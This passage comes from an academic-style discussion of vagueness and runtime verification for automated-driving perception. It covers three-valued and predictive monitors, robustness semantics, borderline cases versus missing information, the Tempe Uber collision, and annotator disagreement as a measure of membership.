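LTL3 counts every sequence of frames as a possible future, including ones that the system could never produce. Predictive monitors exclude those, much as supervaluationists exclude sharpenings that break a penumbral connection. In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) take the possible futures from a model of the system written at design time. If the system does something the model does not allow, their monitor returns a fourth verdict, "rej" (rejected). This verdict means that the predictions no longer have a basis, not that the system violated the requirement.

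The test case is a simulated rover that measures radiation at points in a nuclear waste store. The rover must return to the entrance and abort its mission if a reading is orange or red. After a red reading, the monitor returned false for "the rover completes its mission" two events before the rover aborted, because the model allowed no other outcome. On a normal mission, it returned true for "the rover visits all five points" eight events before the end. The readings reach the monitor already sorted into green, orange and red, so prediction doesn't help determine the radiation level at which orange begins.

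Prediction is slow for large models. In tests with artificial, densely connected models, each event took about 0.3 ms to process with 10 states, 65 ms with 100 and 700 ms with 200. A camera that takes 25 frames a second leaves 40 ms to process each frame. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the delay to their present implementation and suggest replacing the part that makes the predictions.

Fischer's monitor always returns true or false with a measure of confidence, but its verdicts aren't final. He assumes that the system is a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The monitor is not given the chain, but it observes the states and is given a lower limit on the probability of any transition that can occur. It builds the chain most likely to have produced the run, which contains only the states and transitions observed so far. The requirement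 has probability 0 or 1 in that chain, which determines the verdict. The confidence measure compares the likelihood of this chain with that of the most likely chain that would give the opposite verdict.

For example, suppose no transition has a probability below 0.1, and a car has remained in the state "pedestrian ahead, not braking" for 22 steps. In the observed chain it stays there for ever, so the verdict on the open-ended requirement is false. In any chain where the car eventually brakes, it has at least a 10% chance of leaving the state at each step, so the probability of it staying for 22 steps is at most 0.9²², or about 0.1. The odds in favour of the verdict are therefore at least ten to one. If the car then braked and drove on, the verdict could change to true. Fischer proves that with probability 1 the verdict eventually becomes correct and the confidence grows without limit.

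His atomic propositions are sets of states, so monitoring requires specifying which states contain a pedestrian. The ten-to-one odds concern what the car will do, so they are not evidence about whether the person ahead is a pedestrian.

### Logics for detected objects

LTL and Signal Temporal Logic have a fixed list of atoms or signals, but the number of objects in a camera's view changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) therefore adds the quantifiers "for every object in this frame" and "for some object in this frame", and can mark a frame to refer back to it later. Its atoms compare an object's identity, class label and score. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues use, adds spatial relations, so it can express that a car's bounding boxes in successive frames must overlap.

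Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor that evaluates such formulas during a drive. It stores only as many past and future frames as the formula needs, and delays its result if it needs future ones. They connected it to a driving simulator, an object detector and a tracker, which gives each object an identity number and is meant to keep that number the same from frame to frame. One of their requirements is that any object with a score above 0.8 that is not close to the edge of the image must also have been in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. Both thresholds are sharp. For example, the requirement does not apply to an object with a score of 0.79.

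The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of objects a formula mentions at once. With ten objects in view, a formula about pairs may require checking 100 combinations, and a formula about triples 1,000. Checking the requirement about scores took an average of 7 microseconds per frame with two objects, 14 with five and 540 with ten, which is still fast enough for an ordinary camera. STPL is harder to monitor in general, because unrestricted references to marked times make the problem PSPACE-hard. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore identify a fragment that can be monitored in polynomial time, and they check recordings after the drive.

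### When a cyclist becomes a pedestrian

The six KITTI frames in which their detector relabelled a cyclist as a pedestrian are 0.04 seconds apart. In frame 1 the detector's output includes a cyclist with a score of 0.57, presumably the object that became a pedestrian in frame 2. The requirement that an object keeps its class has the following form:

always, for every object x in this frame and every object y in the next: if x and y have the same identity, they have the same class.

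An LTL3 monitor would return "?" in frames 0 and 1 and false in frame 2. It would not need information about what the object really was.

The change of label can be an error even if the object was a borderline case. Suppose the object was the half-mounted cyclist, and she did not move between the frames. Nothing is both a pedestrian and a cyclist, so at least one of the two labels is wrong under every admissible sharpening. "The detector made a mistake" is therefore supertrue. But because she is a borderline case, neither "the mistake was in frame 1" nor "the mistake was in frame 2" is supertrue.

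The answer is different if she moved. Suppose she is person 620 in the row of 1,001 people in frame 1 and person 580 in frame 2. If she weighs 70 kg, this means she shifted 2.8 kg of her weight off the bicycle. If "cyclist" begins at person 600, both labels are correct, but they still violate the requirement. A perfect detector would also violate it by relabelling a cyclist who got off. Keeping the same class is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for labelling an object correctly.

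The better argument for the requirement is that the car uses the label to predict where an object will go. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Several sensors of an Uber test vehicle had detected a pedestrian, but the software did not settle on one class for her and so could not predict her path. A stable label helps prediction even where the meaning of the word permits either label. A tolerant version of the requirement may be enough for this purpose, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the proper class in at least four frames out of five. Unlike the strict version, this one refers to the proper class, so somebody has to decide what that class is for a borderline case.

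The strict version also has a loophole, because it relies on the tracker to match objects between frames. A system that gave her a new identity number whenever her label changed would satisfy it. PerceMon's requirement about scores would catch this if her score was above 0.8, since an object with a new number counts as absent from the previous frame.

### Robustness and membership degrees

Signal Temporal Logic has a quantitative semantics that is easy to mistake for a fuzzy one. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues define it in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026). An atom compares a function h with 0, and the value of h is the atom's robustness. "And" takes the smaller robustness of its parts and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the smallest value over its time window and "eventually" the largest. A formula is satisfied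 when its robustness is at least 0.

These are the minimum and maximum of Gödel's logic, but the numbers have a different meaning. If an obstacle is anything at least 10 cm high, then h is the height in centimetres minus 10. A fuzzy logician might let the membership degree rise evenly from 0 at 5 cm to 1 at 15 cm.

| Height | Robustness of "obstacle" | Membership degree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | −6 | 0 |
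| 9 cm | −1 | 0.4 |
| 11 cm | 1 | 0.6 |
| 30 cm | 20 | 1 |

Robustness measures how far an object is from a predefined sharp boundary. It keeps growing with that distance even among clear cases, whose membership degree stays at 1. A robustness near 0 does not indicate vagueness. For example, a car at 44.9 m/s is close to a limit of 45 m/s but is not a borderline case.

The size of the robustness value also depends on the units. If a car has 0.3 m of clearance and 2 m/s of speed to spare, the robustness of "far enough and slow enough" is 0.3, from the clearance. If clearance is measured in centimetres instead, the spare clearance is 30 and the robustness becomes 2, from the speed. The sign, which gives the ordinary crisp verdict, stays the same.

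A class label, unlike height or speed, doesn't provide a distance to measure. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, obtain one from embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a trained vision network converts images, with similar scenes usually close together. An engineer supplies reference pictures of a concept, and the atom is true if the current image is close enough to one of them. In their example, the pictures show an object that a robot's gripper has not grasped. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409, so "always ungrasped" fails at the fourth frame by about 0.02. With pictures of people on foot, the method could produce an atom for "pedestrian". That atom would still have a sharp boundary, but in a space of image features, where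 a threshold such as 0.409 is harder for an engineer to explain. The threshold comes from calibration data, so the result for a borderline image would depend on how somebody had classified similar ones.

Hoxha and colleagues use robustness to produce another kind of third verdict. Their monitor estimates robustness from images and subtracts a safety margin, calibrated so that the result is no higher than the true value with a probability of at least 90%. It returns "safe" if the result is at least 0 and "uncertain" otherwise. On recorded traffic from Waymo, the better of their two monitors certified 77% of time steps for a rule on front, left and right clearance during a lane change. The rule held at nearly all time steps, so most "uncertain" verdicts concerned safe situations in which the estimate was too imprecise. Here "uncertain" means that the monitor lacks information about a crisp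 quantity. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) introduces further verdicts for this condition.

### One monitor for each sharpening

LTL3 assumes that every infinite run either satisfies a formula or violates it, so its atoms must be crisp before monitoring starts. To monitor a vague requirement, one can run a copy of the monitor for each admissible sharpening. Suppose that the person ahead in the six frames is the half-mounted cyclist, person 600, and that "cyclist" begins at person k. After frame 4, the copies give these verdicts:

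| Deadline requirement | k ≤ 600 (she is a cyclist) | k > 600 (she is a pedestrian) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for pedestrians | ? | false |
| Brake for pedestrians or cyclists | false | false |

The second requirement is superfalse, because the car has violated it wherever the boundary of "cyclist" is drawn. The copies return different verdicts on the first requirement, and no later frame will show which verdict about her was correct. If the car later ignores someone who is clearly on foot, all the copies will return false, but the other person will be the reason.

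Separate verdicts for futures and sharpenings let a developer see why a result is inconclusive. A single monitor that considered them together and returned "?" unless every combination agreed would be simpler, but after frame 4 it would return "?" for the first requirement, just as it would for a car that had braked promptly for everyone it met. The first car's result depends on where the boundary of "pedestrian" is drawn, while the second car's depends only on the rest of the drive.

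## Telling borderline cases from missing information

An LTL3 monitor receives a definite value for every atom in every frame, so only the unseen future can leave its verdict open. In practice, a perception system may have no definite value to pass on. The atom "she is a pedestrian" has no settled value for the half-mounted cyclist, even in full view, because she is a borderline case. A parked van hides another woman below the shoulders. She is either clearly walking or clearly riding, but the car has no evidence about which, so the atom's value is unknown even though she is not a borderline case.

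Writers often use the same word or symbol for borderline cases and missing information. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* observes that people also apply the term "vagueness" to uncertainty about facts, as when everybody agrees on how to count the people in a stadium but doesn't know how many are there. Kleene's third value is also ambiguous. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) interprets it as "unknown", for lack of information, while Crosscombe and Lawry (2016), in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*, reserve it for borderline cases.

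### The conditioning test

Crosscombe and Lawry distinguish "borderline" from "unknown" by what we learn from each. Suppose that anyone below a certain height is definitely short and anyone above a second, greater height is definitely not short. If we learn that Ethel is borderline short, we can infer that her height lies between the two, but learning only that it is unknown whether she is short gives us no new information about her height.

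The same test works on the row of 1,001 people with bicycles, where people 300 to 700 are borderline. The message "she is a borderline pedestrian" reduces the candidates from 1,001 to 401, whereas "it is unknown whether she is a pedestrian" leaves all 1,001.

The test assumes that the cause of the ignorance is unrelated to the person's height or posture. This holds when a van blocks the view, since it hides walkers and riders alike. But if a witness with a clear view says she can't tell whether Ethel is short, Ethel is probably of middling height. So when a witness has good information, her report of ignorance can be evidence of a borderline case.

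The two readings are easy to mix, even in Crosscombe and Lawry's own system. They simulated 100 agents, each with a value of 1, ½ or 0 for every sentence in a small language. When two agents met and one had 1 where the other had 0, both adopted ½. When one had 1 and the other ½, both adopted 1. The second rule would make sense if ½ meant missing information, since an agent without evidence should defer to one who has some. An agent who has found Ethel to be borderline has no such reason to defer. Crosscombe and Lawry can reply that their agents are negotiating how to use the word "short", not pooling measurements. But when agents would combine their beliefs despite contradicting each other on 30% or more of the sentences, almost no borderline values survived 50,000 rounds. Cars that pooled their verdicts this way would soon lose the record that someone was a borderline case.

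### Would a better view settle the matter?

For engineers, a more practical test is whether a better view would settle the classification. If the van drove away, the car's camera would show the hidden woman's feet and reveal whether she is a pedestrian, but no camera angle would settle whether the half-mounted cyclist is one. Developers can often apply this test after a drive by looking at later frames in which the van no longer blocks the view.

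The distinction between borderline cases and missing information does not depend on which theory of vagueness one accepts. Epistemicists count the half-mounted cyclist as a case of ignorance too, but they agree that no sensor could remove that ignorance.

A better view may also reveal a borderline case. If the van drives away and the woman behind it turns out to be astride a bicycle with one foot on the ground, the car has much more information about her, but that information doesn't settle whether she is a pedestrian.

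### Why one symbol goes wrong

Suppose one rule requires a car to stay below 20 km/h near a pedestrian, and another requires it to stay below 30 km/h near anyone else. A car passes the woman behind the van at 40 km/h. She is either a pedestrian or not, and the car has broken a rule in both cases, so a checker should report a violation.

A checker that represents missing evidence by Kleene's ½ will not detect that a rule has been broken. "If she is a pedestrian, the car is below 20 km/h" gets max(1 − ½, 0) = ½, and the rule for the case where she is not a pedestrian also gets ½. Their conjunction gets min(½, ½) = ½, although one of the rules is certainly false. Kleene's tables don't preserve the truth of "she is a pedestrian or she is not".

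If the car passes the half-mounted cyclist at 40 km/h, a supervaluationist again says that it broke the rules, because each admissible sharpening makes one rule or the other false. A logician who uses Kleene's tables for vagueness says that neither rule clearly applied to her, so ½ is the right result. They seriously disagree about borderline cases, but neither has reason to doubt that the woman behind the van either is or isn't a pedestrian. A checker with one symbol and one set of tables has to treat both women alike, so if it gives Kleene's answer for the cyclist, it also gives that answer for the hidden woman, where it is clearly wrong.

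Waiting helps with missing information but not with borderline cases. Suppose a car must stop for pedestrians but may pass cyclists if it leaves 1.5 m of room. It is travelling at 5 m/s towards a woman 15 m ahead and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 2.5 m to stop. Ignoring reaction time, it can delay the decision for (15 − 2.5) ÷ 5 = 2.5 seconds. If she steps out from behind the van after one second, the car can classify her in time. If she is the half-mounted cyclist and keeps the same posture, waiting the full 2.5 seconds won't make her any easier to classify.

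Treating missing information as a borderline case is more dangerous than the reverse. A specification may sensibly allow either label for a borderline case. But if it uses the same symbol for missing evidence, it also allows either label for someone who is clearly a pedestrian but whom the car failed to detect. A manufacturer could then excuse the failure by pointing to a dirty lens.

### A record with room for both

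*A Tutorial Introduction to the Logic of Parametric Probability* (2012) suggests a way to tell borderline cases from missing information. Mathematicians who don't know the value of an integer consider the set of integers it might be, rather than adding a new integer called "unknown". Likewise, in a logic with a third value, not knowing a sentence's value is different from knowing that it has the third value.

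For a vague predicate, we can therefore keep three classifications, true, borderline and false, and record which of them the evidence leaves open. There are seven possible records for "pedestrian":

| Still possible | Example | Could a better view help? |
|---|---|---|
| True | a person on foot in full view | no need |
| False | a lamp post in full view | no need |
| Borderline | the half-mounted cyclist in full view | no |
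| True or false | a distant shape, either a person standing or a signpost | yes |
| True or borderline | near foot on the ground, far side of the bicycle out of sight | yes, but perhaps only to show that she is borderline |
| Borderline or false | near foot on the pedal, far side out of sight | yes, with the same proviso |
| True, borderline or false | a person hidden below the shoulders | yes, with the same proviso |

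The last three records all mean "unknown whether borderline". The woman behind the van gets the last one, because the car can't rule out that she is half-mounted too.

A checker evaluates a requirement in each open possibility, using the sharpenings for any that are borderline. For example, the car must brake for a pedestrian or cyclist within 20 m. If the hidden woman is walking, she is a pedestrian. If she is riding, she is a cyclist. If she is half-mounted, "pedestrian or cyclist" is supertrue, provided every sharpening counts anybody moving with a bicycle as one or the other. The car must brake in all three cases, so if it doesn't, the checker can report a violation without knowing which case is actual.

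This works only if the checker stores the possibilities for both words together. If it kept separate records for "pedestrian" and "cyclist", each would contain all three classifications, and the checker could not exclude the combination "neither". Joint records can become large, since ten hidden people with three possibilities each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, although many requirements concern one person at a time.

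### Monitors with imperfect information

An ordinary monitor assumes that any atom missing from its input is false. Angelo Ferrando and Vadim Malvone show in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* how this leads to wrong final verdicts. In their example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste. Its monitor cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one of three kinds of radiation from another, so the input omits them:

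| Step | What happens | What the ordinary monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | barrel 1, with a cut and gamma radiation | barrel 1 |
| 2 | barrel 2, with a cut and gamma radiation; the rover heads back to base | barrel 2; heads back to base |
| 3 | a cut | nothing |
| 4 | the rover gives a warning | a warning |

One property requires that at some point the rover inspects a barrel without a cut and then goes on to the next barrel. The monitor receives "barrel 1" with no cut, then "barrel 2", and returns "true", although barrel 1 had a cut. Another property requires that the rover never heads back to base unless there is gamma radiation. At step 2, the monitor returns "false", although there was gamma radiation and the rover was right to leave. With full information, the monitor would have returned an inconclusive verdict in both cases. A monitor's "true" and "false"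 are final, so it would never correct either mistake.

Ferrando and Malvone replace each atom with two, one for "it is true" and one for "it is false". If the monitor receives neither, the atom is undefined. Atoms that the monitor can't distinguish share one pair, and the shared atom is true or false only when all of them agree. Suppose the monitor can't distinguish a cut from a stain. At step 0 there is neither, so the shared atom is false. At step 1 there is a cut but no stain, so the shared atom is undefined.

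The new monitor has six possible verdicts. True, false and undefined are final. "Never false" means that the property may still turn out true or undefined, and "never true" means that it may still turn out false or undefined. The last verdict, "?", leaves all three outcomes open. On the rover's run, the property about moving on gets "never false", because the undefined step 1 might have satisfied it. The property about returning to base gets "never true", because the undefined step 2 might have violated it. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor returns plain "true" or "false", a monitor with full information would return the same verdict.

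The undefined value concerns the present, not the future. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2023) draw the same contrast in *3vLTL*, which presents a tool that builds automata for formulas with an undefined value. Their third value represents imperfect information about the system, while the third value in runtime verification keeps the monitor impartial.

These monitors still discard some of the evidence. At step 1 the barrel has a cut or a rust stain, but both words refer to the same undefined atom, so "a cut or a rust stain" is undefined. If the car could not distinguish "pedestrian" from "cyclist" for the woman behind the van, "pedestrian or cyclist" would be undefined too, and the monitor could not report that the car should have braked. An engineer can fix this by adding a separate atom, "person ahead", that the car can observe.

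A more advanced version of the monitor can use extra resources to tell apart observations that it would otherwise confuse. Suppose telling cuts from stains takes 2 units of a resource such as battery power, and telling the kinds of radiation apart takes 3. The monitor compares the resources each distinction needs with how much the atoms matter to the formula. With 2 units available, it separates cuts from stains and can return "true" for "at some point there is a cut and the next step brings a warning", since step 3 has the cut and step 4 the warning. Making both distinctions at once would take 5 units, but a version that chooses again at regular intervals can sometimes manage with 3 by separating one group after the other.

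Better views wouldn't help classify the half-mounted cyclist, because she is already clearly visible. A monitor that labelled her "undefined" would keep collecting them anyway. To prevent this, the engineer would have to add a separate value for borderline cases, which Ferrando and Malvone's monitors don't have.

### Where vagueness enters a perception system

Missing information has many causes, and engineers need to know which of them they can reduce. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, describe perception as a triangle. Its corners are the situation on the road, the sensor data and a conceptual representation, such as "a pedestrian, standing still". Perception goes from the road to the concept by way of the data. They define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider,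 and list seven factors that make the result uncertain when developers train the system on labelled examples:

| Factor | What causes the uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | people interpret the definition differently | is the half-mounted cyclist a rider? |
| 2. Coverage | training and test data leave out relevant situations | no pictures of wheelchair users |
| 3. Situation | the scene limits what anyone can observe | a van hides the person's legs |
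| 4. Sensors | range, resolution, noise or placement | the image is too coarse to show her foot |
| 5. Labelling | annotators disagree or make slips | two annotators label her differently |
| 6. Model | nobody knows exactly what the model has learned | low confidence in a detection |
| 7. Operation | the road or the sensors differ from those in training | a misaligned camera |

The vagueness of "pedestrian" belongs under the first factor, conceptual uncertainty. It also affects the second factor, because developers can't tell whether pictures of half-mounted cyclists count as examples of pedestrians, and the fifth, because annotators label such cases differently. The second and fifth factors both affect the model. The woman behind the van belongs under the third factor. Conceptual uncertainty is broader than vagueness. For example, "within a road" might or might not include the pavement,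 and the writer can fix that by saying which.

Czarnecki and Salay represent perceptual uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible states of the world, where each probability is the credibility that a given state is the true one. This works for the woman behind the van, who might be walking with probability 0.7 or riding with probability 0.3, but not for the class of the half-mounted cyclist, because even a perfect system, certain of her posture, speed and position, would have no correct class to report. If a safety requirement limits the uncertainty about a person's class, developers cannot meet it for her, however much they improve their sensors and data.

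A specification could instead limit the uncertainty about features that do have true values. Czarnecki and Salay already want the specification to include a pedestrian's pose, extent and movement. Somebody would then have to stipulate how the car should treat each posture, which is a decision about the concept that no measurement can replace.

### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona, pushing a bicycle at her left side, when an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed her. According to the final report of the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, the vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software could classify objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", meaning unknown. It produced the following sequence:

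| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
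| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It therefore treated the pedestrian as stationary after most changes, and as travelling along the lane when her class stayed the same for long enough. It did not predict that she would walk across the road into the car's path.

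She was a pedestrian by Czarnecki and Salay's definition because she was on foot, so she was not a borderline case. The English court in *Crank v Brooks* also classed a woman pushing a bicycle over a crossing as a pedestrian. The labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" were wrong, and "other" reflected missing information about a question that had an answer.

The sensors had collected enough evidence to answer it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified her as a pedestrian about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was Uber's own simulation of software with many changes, so it indicates that the data could support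 the right label but does not show how much better classification alone would have achieved.

Other failures came from the class scheme and how the software used it. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and assumed it would stay where it was, so the car ignored the object unless it was directly in the way. A car should prepare for a wider range of paths when it doesn't know what an object is, but this one prepared only for the object to stand still. Deleting the previous positions was also a design choice, since a change of label gives no reason to doubt where an object has been.

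Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet (116 m) away. It could have predicted her crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. There were also other causes. The software held back braking for one second after it recognised the emergency, and the operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

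Vagueness could have caused the same failure even with perfect evidence. Suppose the half-mounted cyclist had been pushing herself across the road in a posture close to the software's boundary between pedestrians and cyclists. As she shifted her weight, even an error-free classifier would have kept changing her label, and the software would have discarded her previous positions with each change.

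Uber's later software keeps an object's previous positions when its class changes. This protects both a person whom the classifier misidentifies and one who is a borderline case of "pedestrian". A developer can use recorded drives to check that no change of class deletes an object's previous positions, without deciding whether anyone in the recording is a pedestrian.

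## Annotator disagreement as a measure of membership

So far, we have only stipulated that the half-mounted cyclist is a cyclist to degree 0.6 and a pedestrian to degree 0.4. One way to measure these degrees is to show many people her picture and count how many use each word.

### The share of speakers

The mathematician Émile Borel observed in 1907 that speakers differ in how they apply words such as "heap". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought that questions about whether such a word applies were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", and suggested a smooth curve of judgments in place of a sharp step. In 1937 the philosopher Max Black suggested obtaining such a curve by asking many speakers about each object in a series that runs from clear cases to clear non-cases, and comparing how many apply the word with how many withhold it. He called the resulting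 curve a consistency profile, which slopes for a vague word instead of dropping at one point as it does for a crisp word.

Fuzzy logicians later used the same idea to explain what a membership degree is. On the voting interpretation,

degree to which x is F = speakers who call x F ÷ speakers asked

Suppose each speaker has a minimum height for "tall", and these minimums follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A person 175 cm in height is then tall to degree 0.16, a person of 180 cm to degree 0.5 and a person of 185 cm to degree 0.84.

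*Functional Distributional Semantics* (Emerson and Copestake, 2016) similarly defines a predicate's meaning as a function that gives the probability that a speaker will judge that the predicate applies to an object. On this reading, membership is a statistical notion, contrary to Zadeh's view, although the probability concerns only what speakers will say.

### Fifty annotators

Suppose 50 annotators look at her picture, and 30 choose "cyclist" and 20 "pedestrian". Her degree as a cyclist is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, but another 50 people might have split differently. Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, estimate the range of plausible shares with Bayesian statistics. They treat every possible share as equally likely at first, then update on the answers. With two labels, the result is a beta distribution whose parameters are each count plus one,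 here 31 and 21. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from about 0.46 to 0.72. Because this range includes values below 0.5, these 50 answers do not establish that most speakers would call her a cyclist.

Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 370 annotators. Counting judgments could also answer Keefe's question of whether her coat is red to degree 0.322 or 0.321, but it would take more than three million speakers.

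The count also depends on who takes part. People's own height influences whom they call tall, and regular cyclists may well use "cyclist" differently from people who never ride. More answers from the same group would make the share more precise but would not show that it was the right group to ask.

### CIFAR-10H

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes CIFAR-10H, the best-known dataset of such shares. The dataset covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". For each image it gives a label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. The researchers collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people online, about 51 per image. Each participant sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels, arranged around the picture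 in an order that varied between participants. They worked as quickly and accurately as possible, without a time limit. The researchers checked attention with an obvious image every 20 trials and excluded 14 participants who scored below 75% on these.

They then trained eight kinds of neural network twice on these images, once with the usual single label for each image and once with the full distribution. They tested the networks on other CIFAR-10 images and on less similar images, such as gazelles in place of deer. Cross-entropy in the table is a penalty that grows as a network assigns less probability to the correct label.

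| Average over eight networks | Trained on single labels | Trained on distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy, less similar images | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy, less similar images | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The gains in accuracy are small. The larger change is that the networks trained on distributions were much less confident when they were wrong.

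Peterson and colleagues also attacked networks with small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. Under a one-step attack, networks trained on distributions had roughly half the cross-entropy of those trained on single labels, and five of the eight were more accurate, in one case at 29% rather than 17%. Training on distributions gave little protection against a stronger attack in many steps, which reduced accuracy to 1%, compared with 0% for the networks trained on single labels.

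These results do not show that the shares measure vagueness. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers chose them partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about what the pictures show. Participants also could not answer "I can't tell" or "neither".

### Label distributions for road users

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) collected distributions of answers about pedestrians in KITTI, the driving dataset whose scoring rules exclude some image areas. For each box, they could ask 11 people directly whether it contained a pedestrian, or ask 11 people whether it contained a real human and 11 what the person was doing, with options that included "walking/running/standing" and "riding/driving a vehicle". The table shows the average width of the 95% interval around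 the resulting share and the working time required.

| Method | Answers per box | Width of interval | Seconds per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about "pedestrian" | 11 | 0.41 | 38 |
| Two simpler questions | 22 | 0.29 | 57 |
| Two questions, more answers where people disagree | 33 | 0.26 | 78 |
| Final dataset, with duplicate boxes merged | 48 | 0.24 | 125 |

Three experts rated 200 boxes from the final dataset as "clearly" a pedestrian, "maybe" or "no", to check whether the shares match what individuals find unclear. The average share for the "maybe" boxes was 0.48. This is good evidence that, on average, people split over the objects that an individual finds doubtful.

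*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four datasets, with at least 11 annotators per box. On KITTI, expert judgments again followed the shares, but only loosely. The boxes that experts considered doubtful had an average share of 0.42 for the class in question, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so many boxes were far from the average.

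They also found that the form of the question can change the answer. Annotators saw the class already proposed for the box, so the researchers repeated the question without the proposal on a small sample. For kitchen objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the proposal raised the share for the proposed class by an average of 16.8 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced this effect to 7.2 points. There was no such increase on KITTI. If suggesting an answer can raise a share from 0.6 to 0.77, a specification that relies on shares must also fix the wording of the question.

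### Four causes of disagreement

A 30-to-20 split among annotators can come from slips, poor images, different readings of the instructions or vagueness. The share of annotators who apply the predicate is a membership degree only if the split comes from vagueness. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the cause is often real ambiguity in the concept rather than error. But experts can also persistently disagree because an image is too dark, so persistence alone does not identify the cause. Developers can learn more about the cause by changing one condition at a time.

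| Cause | Same person labels it again | Better image | Tighter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually corrects the label | little change | little change |
| Poor image | may guess differently | agreement | agreement only if a rule says how to guess |
| Different readings of the instructions | repeats the label | no change | agreement |
| Vagueness | repeats it or wavers | no change | agreement by stipulation |

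Slips are easiest to recognise when an annotator's answers form a pattern. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a street scene in which four of five annotators labelled one figure a pedestrian and another a bicycle, while the fifth apparently swapped the two labels. The paper attributes most four-to-one splits to mistakes, but an object that 80% of speakers would call a pedestrian produces the same split 41% of the time. A single split is therefore weak evidence of a slip.

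Repeated labelling has a similar weakness, because people also change their minds about borderline cases, as Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found in a 1978 experiment cited by Emerson and Copestake. Slips and wavering should still be distributed differently along a whole series. In the row of 1,001 people with bicycles, slips would be scattered over everyone, including people who are clearly on foot, while wavering would be concentrated between persons 300 and 700. The clear cases also show how often annotators slip. If annotators mislabel 2% of clear cases, there is a 20% chance that at least one of 11 will slip, so a ten-to-one split is weak evidence that a case is borderline, but slips alone could not plausibly produce a 30-to-20 split.

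Poor images cause much of the disagreement among annotators of road scenes. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, studied EuroCity Persons, a dataset of pedestrians and riders. They used a model to predict how annotators would answer "is this a human being?" and found that figures with more ambiguous predicted answers were more often partly hidden by another object. When they removed the most ambiguous examples from a detector's training data, the detector made fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people, especially partly hidden ones. Deleting contested images to get rid of vagueness may therefore mainly remove partly hidden people.

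Annotators can report a poor image themselves if the form lets them. Schwirten and colleagues allow the answer "?", and Klugmann and colleagues allow "can't solve". But the benefit is lost if a developer then combines everything into one number. Schwirten and colleagues measure ambiguity as

1 − (1 − u) × 2 × |s − ½|

where u is the share of "?" answers and s is the share of "yes" among the rest. Suppose 50 people answer "is she a cyclist?" about two women. The first gets 30 "yes" and 20 "no", so her ambiguity is 1 − 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. The second gets 10 "yes" and 40 "?", so hers is 1 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.8 as well. A better photograph would help with the second woman but perhaps not with the first.

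Vagueness and different readings of the instructions are the hardest causes of disagreement to separate, because tighter instructions remove both kinds of disagreement. One has to ask the writer whether they had already made the decision stated in the new instruction, such as that e-scooter riders count as cyclists, or whether it is a new decision, such as how to label a woman with one foot on the ground.

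### Shares for compound phrases

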